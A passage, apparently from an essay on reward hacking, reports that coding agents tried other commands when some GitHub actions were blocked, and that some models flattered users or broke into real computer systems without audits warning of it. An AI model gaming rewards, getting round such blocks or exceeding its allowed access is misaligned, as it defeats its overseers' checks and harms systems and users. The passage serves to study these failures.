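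Rogero also reproduces the Qwen team's comparison of a coding model's benchmark performance during training with and without a blocker for reward hacking. When the team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried other commands to get around this. Fixing one fault therefore didn't show that the reward was sound, because the agents kept looking for others.

Published cases are also poor evidence of how often rewards fail. Users had noticed both the flattery and the goblins before OpenAI explained them, and Anthropic described its faulty environments after its models had broken into real computer systems. A company that searches its rollouts thoroughly may report more failures than one that searches little. In a later assessment of those break-ins, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It also says it is setting clear criteria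 for what it will publish about its models' behaviour beyond its system cards, and when.
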